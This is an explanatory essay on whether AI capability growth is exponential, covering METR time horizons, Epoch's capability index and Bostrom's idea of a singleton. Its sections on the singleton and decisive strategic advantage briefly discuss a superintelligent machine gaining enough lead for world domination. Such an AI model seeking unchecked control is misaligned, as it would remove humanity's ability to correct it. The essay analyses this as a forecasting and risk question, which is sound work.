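# Is progress toward superintelligence exponential, and what does that imply for when a singleton might arise?

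## Growth curves, superintelligence and the singleton

A superintelligence would be an intellect far more capable than any human at nearly everything that takes thought. People who forecast when one might exist often start by plotting some measure of what AI systems can do against time and extending the curve. Some think the measure grows by the same factor every year, some think that factor is increasing, and some expect the measure to level off. Their forecasts can differ by years or decades.

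In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He included a decisive lead in AI as one way a singleton could arise. How fast AI improves might therefore affect who ends up in charge of the world, as well as when very capable machines appear.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each period, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor each period. Exponential growth therefore has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, or the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, t is the number of periods since the start, and every example starts at 1.

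| Growth | General formula | Example | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | 1 + t | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Exponential | a × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time | 2^t | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hyperbolic | C/(T − t), where T is the date of infinity | 12/(12 − t) | 1, 2, 4, 8 at t = 0, 6, 9, 10.5 |
| Logistic | K/(1 + c × 2^(−t/d)), where K is the ceiling | 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4; then 91 at t = 10 |

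In the hyperbolic row, the doublings take 6 periods, then 3, then 1.5. The next takes 0.75, and infinitely many more fit in before t = 12. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite time. The formula 2^(t²) gives 1, 2, 16 and 512 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. It eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every t.

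The formulas differ in what determines the speed of growth. An exponential quantity grows in proportion to its present size, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. In the hyperbolic example, growth is proportional to the square of the present size, so a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. A logistic quantity grows in proportion to both its size and the room left below the ceiling, so its growth slows as it nears the ceiling.

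Early on, the curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose something starts at 1 and reaches 2 after six periods. At the halfway point, a straight line would put it at 1.5, an exponential at 1.41 and the hyperbolic example at 1.33. Measurement error can easily hide differences that small. By t = 10.5, the three are at 2.75, 3.4 and 8. The S-curve is likewise hard to identify early, since the logistic row in the table stays within 7% of the exponential row for the first three periods, and nothing in those values shows where the ceiling is.

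Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth bends over and flattens out. Hyperbolic growth curves upward, and logistic growth runs nearly straight before it levels off. Much of the argument about AI progress is an argument about whether a line on a logarithmic chart is straight and, if it isn't, which way it bends. (This presumes a quantity for which "twice as much" means something, and for a test score that is far from obvious.)

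Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) plotted the last 10,000 years of world economic output on a linear scale, and the result looks like a flat line with a vertical spike at the end. This shape is partly an artefact of the scale, because any exponential looks this way when plotted over a long enough period, even though its growth rate is constant. But the economy's growth rate did change. Bostrom cited estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. On a logarithmic chart, these would be three straight segments, each far steeper than the last. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom put little weight on the pattern and told readers that his book was not about "exponential growth".

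In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "fast", but savings at 1% interest also grow exponentially, and they take about seventy years to double. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarised a proposal of Bostrom's by remarking that slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential". A true exponential has no end, so the word presumably refers to the current run of rapid progress. The forecasters disagree about whether progress is exponential in the strict sense, and someone who expects a slowdown can still accept that the last few years were very fast.

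### Superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

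The definition in general use today comes from *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom applied the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. AISafety.info's introductory page, *What is "superintelligence"?*, explains that a program can beat every human at chess without coming close to qualifying, because chess is only one domain. The same page notes that a superintelligence need not be artificial, since a human with enough technological enhancement would count.

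Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, set a stricter test in his 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent*. In each cognitive domain, a superintelligence must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible. The second condition covers games like tic-tac-toe, in which even perfect play can only draw against a competent human.

None of these definitions sets a threshold that could be marked on a growth curve. Superintelligence could also take more than one form. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes three: a mind so fast that the outside world would seem very slow to it, a collective of many smaller intellects, and a mind that can do tasks humans cannot do in practice, much as humans outdo other animals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declined to define the term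 precisely, on the ground that his argument did not need a precise definition. A forecast does need one, because two people reading the same curve will get different dates if they choose different thresholds.

The idea that progress might speed up as it nears the threshold dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any man in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This is the limiting case of a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

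The loop might not produce exponential growth in the strict sense. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, objects that intelligence can grow at a rate proportional to its own level only if it is a single quantity. Human cognitive abilities look more like a bundle of separate skills, some of which have little to do with building AI. Intelligence could be defined as a single number, but then it is unclear whether a system with a high number would be good at designing AI. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. That seems right, and it would preserve the feedback loop, but it leaves open which of the variables to plot.

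### The singleton

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In Bostrom's sense, the single member is the agency at the top of the world order. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

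A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else is strong enough to thwart. If all advanced cultures came to share fundamentally the same values, Bostrom was also willing to call those values, together with the people who hold them, an agency in the broad sense he intended. The same goes for a moral code that enforces itself, for example by telling its followers to favour one another until everybody else benefits from joining. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, loosely describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

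A singleton need not involve AI, and it need not feel like one boss giving orders. It can contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost invisible in daily life. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

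The term also doesn't imply approval. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he thought some of these might have no other solution. His examples include arms races with future weapons and a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources. The drawback is that the whole world depends on one order. When a state goes bad today, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. Nothing outside a bad world order could correct it, and with good enough surveillance and security technology it might last forever.

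Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not. He based this partly on the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. He also saw the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars, as a sign that another catastrophe could push states toward a common authority. He thought surveillance and AI might make a singleton easier to create, but widespread cryptography could make the centralised kinds harder.

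### From the curve to the singleton

Explaining how AI could lead to a singleton also requires the concept of a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives Bostrom's definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, and dominating the world may require much more than threatening to destroy it.

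Commenters on Grace's summary argued over whether the United States held a decisive strategic advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have struck Soviet cities and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The United States did not try, and a decisive strategic advantage leads to a singleton only if the agent holding it uses it to form one.

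The growth curve affects both when superintelligence arrives and how far ahead the first one will be.

A worked example in Bostrom's 1998 paper shows how the date depends on the growth curve, although it concerns computing power and not intelligence itself. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain by simulating every neuron individually might take up to 10^17 operations a second, about sixteen doublings more. He wrote that supercomputers would reach that level around 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months, and around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, so a six-month difference in doubling time moved the date by nine years. (Strict arithmetic gives dates a year or two earlier.) He added that assuming steady doubling probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, and that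 exponential growth in computing could not continue indefinitely under known physics, since even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time.

Imagine two projects that follow the same path, one of them a single period behind. If progress is exponential and doubles every period, the follower always has half of what the leader has. If progress follows the hyperbolic example, the follower has 1.7 against the leader's 2 at t = 6, and 8 against the leader's 24 at t = 11.5, so the same delay leaves it much further behind. Bostrom makes the same point, according to Grace's summary: if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Such a gap might not be enough for the leader to dominate everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed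 a dissent to the same post, expected technology to spread too widely for a small group to dominate.

Talk of a "first to arrive" also assumes a moment of arrival. Bostrom allowed in 2026 that there may instead be a more continuous process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy, in which case the arrival would be spread over years. The growth curve matters much less for other routes to a singleton. If the world's nations founded an effective common government after a great war, that would be a singleton regardless of the state of AI.

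## How AI progress is measured, and why the scale decides the shape of the curve

Capability has no natural unit, so anyone who plots AI progress has to choose a scale. The same test results can follow a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on another.

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their games. That is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, charted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s on and found a nearly straight line over more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. The post concluded that exponential inputs had produced only linear progress. But measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs improved exponentially.

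Test scores in percent produce a third shape, an S-curve. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for AI models on subjects from history to genetics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much higher. Scores level off because of this limit in the exam, so the leveling off isn't evidence of a limit on AI. Researchers then write a harder exam, on which scores start near the bottom again and aren't comparable with the old ones.

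Two groups have built scales that outlast any single exam, and most of the forecasts in this debate rest on one or the other.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a task by how long it takes a person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this scale is useful because it covers any task, so one chart can include both a model that can barely write a paragraph and one that writes whole programs.

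Kwa and colleagues started with about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

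The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that one can rewrite as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the passes and fails. If t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

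Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio of the two implies a β of almost exactly 1, so the curve puts the model's chance of success at 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

The 59 minutes refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. AI models usually finish much faster when they succeed. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

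Finally, METR plots h on a logarithmic axis against each model's release date. The points lie near a straight line, so h has grown roughly exponentially. But the formula contains h only in the ratio t/h, so METR could equally have reported the logarithm of h as its measure of ability. The chart would look the same with an ordinary axis, and the growth in measured ability would be roughly linear.

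### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress without using human time. Its index, the ECI, borrows from item response theory, a method for analysing exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of answers. Because these estimates depend on each other, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together come closest to reproducing the whole table.

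METR's method is related to item response theory. Kwa and colleagues also fit a logistic curve, but they set each task's difficulty in advance from how long humans took to complete it, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, applied the idea to whole benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

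score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above scores 73% and a model three units above scores 95%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That fills only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but two models that never sat the same test can still be compared through others that sat both.

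Averages lose some information. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without changing any answers. Estimating the difficulty of individual questions avoids this, and the results can be fairly stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used twelve models to rate questions in maths and coding tests. It then left out each model in turn and found average correlations with the original ratings of at least 0.97. This rules out dependence on any one model, but not a blind spot that all twelve share.

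The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes the published index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

Differences between ECI scores reflect differences in what models can do. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19%. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

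That linearity comes from the formula, though, and an equivalent formula gives a different curve. If we define A as e^C and B as e^D, the predicted score becomes A^α / (A^α + B^α), which is the same percentage as before for every model on every benchmark. But when C rises linearly, A rises exponentially, and we can't use benchmark results to determine which of the two is the real capability.

### From points to doublings

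Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, if the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months and grows eightfold each year. After three years, the index has gained 45 points and the horizon is 512 times as long. Analysts could therefore truthfully describe the same models' progress as linear or exponential, depending on which measure they use.

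If β is the same for every model, the conversion works equally well for the 50% and 80% horizons, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

Ho and colleagues directly fitted the link between a model's capability score, C, and its time horizon. On their raw scale, before Epoch converts it into index points, the horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58). The table compares the results of this formula for four models with the 50% horizons that METR measured with its original tasks.

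| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |

Capability rose by 1.05 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which by the formula makes the horizon 48 times as long, so the horizon doubles about every 0.19 units. Epoch puts the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. The same gap is 0.68 to 0.84 units, depending on the version of Sonnet, so one doubling takes between 4.5 and 5.5 points.

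The link between ECI points and METR's time horizon is still only a correlation among past models (with an R² of 0.85), and it could change. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the ECI covers a wider range of tests. If developers improved coding much faster than everything else, the horizon would double with a gain of fewer than 5 ECI points.

The meaning of "accelerating" also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) treats a straight line in the ECI, or in the logarithm of the horizon, as steady progress. By that standard, a horizon that doubled every four months forever would not be accelerating, although each doubling would add more hours than the last. If the logarithm of the horizon grew exponentially, the horizon in hours would grow double-exponentially.

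I don't think the question of which shape is right has an answer until someone ties the scale to an effect in the world. If a firm values AI by the wages it would pay for the longest job it can hand over, a horizon that doubles steadily gives it exponentially growing value. If each doubling instead lets AI take over another 3% of the work in an office, the effect is linear, and it stops when the work runs out. One of the time horizon paper's main authors warned in a January 2026 post for METR that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more effort. He wrote that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

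### Objections to human time as a unit

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the vertical axis of METR's chart arbitrary. How long it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the length of the passage. They thought one could probably assemble two reasonable sets of tasks on which GPT-4 scores 50%, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and that its 4-minute horizon therefore means little. They also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years.

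They are right about the level. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well within METR's own tasks, where its logarithm accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates, but other tasks behave differently. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model could do it. The METR author admits to still not knowing why.

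The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves, because it would stay the same even if every horizon on the chart were ten times too long. Computer-use horizons are short, but they were growing at a similar rate to the software ones, which partly answers the complaint that METR tested only software. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

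Another criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program has to be able to score them, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalize a single mistake. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or real-time coordination, and Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper scored above 30% on the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result.

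Task length must account for some of that low figure, since success rates on messier tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points from January 2023, as much as on the cleaner ones. But even the messier half was fairly clean. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The similar trends suggest that AI is improving as quickly on slightly messy work as on clean work, but they are weak evidence about research.

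The measurements of how long humans take are also unreliable, especially for long tasks. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional network, and objects that hourly pay rewarded them for going slowly. But the pay scheme also rewarded speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn another $100 by taking an extra hour, but could lose a $400 bonus for being fastest. The choice of people is a bigger problem. On fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, a difference of two to four doublings.

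In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for tasks with no human time, whose length a researcher had to guess. Random errors like these make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

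An error in a measured time horizon distorts the growth rate more over a short stretch of the curve than over a long one. From GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes is nearly eleven doublings. If the true endpoint were half as long, there would be nearly ten, and the doubling time would be about 10% longer. Over a single year with two measured doublings, the same correction would leave only one, halving the growth rate. The METR author reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human completion times. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range where that year's leading models were advancing.

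METR has since enlarged the set to about 230 tasks, but models have been catching up with it. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

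Near the top of the range, even the choice of curve affects the measured horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance than the model actually achieved. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

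Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold itself, because he regards unreliability as the main problem with today's AI and a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. METR also reports 80% horizons. In the original paper, these were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same pace. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability but can't show it. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass 99% of them, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

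The author stands by the long-run slope and the use of the horizon to compare models that differ enormously, but rejects precise readings for any one model. That defence is enough for judging whether growth has been roughly exponential in human hours over several years, but it doesn't support much argument about the last few months.

### Measuring past human level

A forecast of superintelligence needs a scale that keeps its meaning far beyond the tasks measured so far, but the time a task takes a human starts to lose its meaning well before that point. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, which METR's tasks don't include. The METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon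 could do a person's three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job unaided, and says there is no right answer because the tasks include no such interaction. Human time can't measure tasks that no human could ever complete, because those tasks have no human completion time.

Epoch notes that the ECI, like Elo, has no maximum. But it can only place a model between benchmarks that the model partly passes, and its difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models had yet scored well. Someone also has to write those tests and know the right answers. The scale doesn't show where human performance falls, though every definition of superintelligence refers to it.

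Elo ratings continued to work after chess programs surpassed humans. Programs can play each other, the rules decide who has won, and a 100-point lead still means winning 64% of the time, even when no human could beat either player. Few other activities have an opponent and an undisputed result. A superintelligence would also have to exceed people in nearly all activities, and even on a perfect scale for software skill, AI could reach the superhuman range years before it did so in some skill that improves more slowly.

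## The view that progress is steadily exponential

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling about every year. He projected the trend forward ten years, a thousandfold increase, and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. People who expect AI progress to stay exponential usually cite this trend, known as Moore's law, as a precedent. An industry can evidently sustain exponential growth for a long time, though in this case the doubling time changed after ten years.

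The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised the idea in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next, and that when one way of computing reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He claimed that growth in computing was faster than exponential, though people often cite him for steady exponential growth. By his figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

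The case for steady growth in AI requires inputs that grow exponentially and a stable relation between those inputs and what the models can do. It does not depend on Kurzweil's law.

### Inputs that multiply

Developers improve models largely by using more computing power, or compute, in training and by finding algorithms that make better use of it. Estimates of growth in the compute used to train leading models range from about three to five times a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain in efficiency of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

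These gains multiply. If compute grows by a factor of 3.5 each year and efficiency by 2.8, the product, which researchers call effective compute, grows about tenfold a year for leading training runs. Multiplying the low estimates gives annual growth by a factor of about 5, and multiplying the high ones gives about 26.

Now suppose that a model's time horizon h is a power of its effective compute E:

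h = c × E^k

If effective compute E grows tenfold every year, the horizon h grows by a factor of 10^k every year, which is exponential growth whatever the value of k. METR's doubling time of 196.5 days for the period since 2019 means the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, which would make k about 0.56. The doubling time changes only if k or the growth rate of effective compute changes.

To keep multiplying the compute they use, AI developers have to multiply their spending too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, a developer that wants 3.5 times as much compute next year has to spend about 2.5 times as much. Revenue has been growing faster than that. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew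 by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026.

That apparent acceleration could come from adding up two steady exponentials. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company takes in $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another takes in $10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total keeps accelerating until the faster company makes up nearly all of it. After that, the total's growth depends on whether that company can keep up its old rate with no market share left to take.

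Todd also found that the price of compute had just risen by 30% in four months, the first sharp increase. If the price keeps rising, the same growth in revenue will pay for less growth in compute.

### METR's doubling times

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted their data, which ran to March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

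In January 2026, METR (2026) re-tested 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks and published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column gives the new doubling times as growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
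| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The doubling time falls by more than half when the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024. This is the most direct evidence against a single exponential, which would have the same doubling time from any starting date.

The size of the fall in doubling time depends partly on the tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 196.5-day doubling time still relies on old estimates for those models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But the doubling time also falls with later starting dates on the old tasks, so the new tasks can't fully explain the fall.

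Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain it either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart implies.

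Estimates of the doubling time based on a year or two of data have been unstable. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had previously seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) could produce an eight-hour horizon by that point. GPT-5 reached only two or three hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Five months later, using newer models and tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

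These rates produce very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extrapolating from that to the end of 2026 gives a horizon of about 22 hours if horizons double every 196.5 days, 45 hours if they double every 130.8 days, and 124 hours if they double every 88.6 days.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. As she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra decided her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

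Cotra may well have been right to revise it, but Opus 4.6's horizon is weak evidence about the growth rate. Two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the slow trend predicts a horizon of about 7 hours and the fast one just under 10, and METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes both. Lee likewise concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. Cotra's better evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that were longer than eight hours, at least some of the time.

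Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although the models remained weaker at work that requires judgement.

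### The same change of pace in the ECI

Growth in the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, with data to December 2025, estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 figure was 14 points a year.

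If roughly 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 to 15 points a year means one about every four months. METR's own figures are a doubling every six and a half months since 2019 and every three months since 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent. Both lean towards code and other work with checkable answers, and the 5-point conversion comes from comparing models that appear on both scales.

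The index is also the best evidence that growth has been steady since the change. Adding another nine months of models left the estimated rate at 14 points a year, whereas continuous acceleration should have raised it.

Someone who still believes in a single exponential could call the period since 2024 a temporary spurt. Reinforcement learning used to take up a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could scale it up much faster than the budget itself. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as total compute, and the old pace should return. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, a gain equal to two years' progress at the old rate. Horizons would then grow at the old rate from that higher level. This explanation is coherent, but the ECI showed no sign of a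 return to the old pace by September 2026.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

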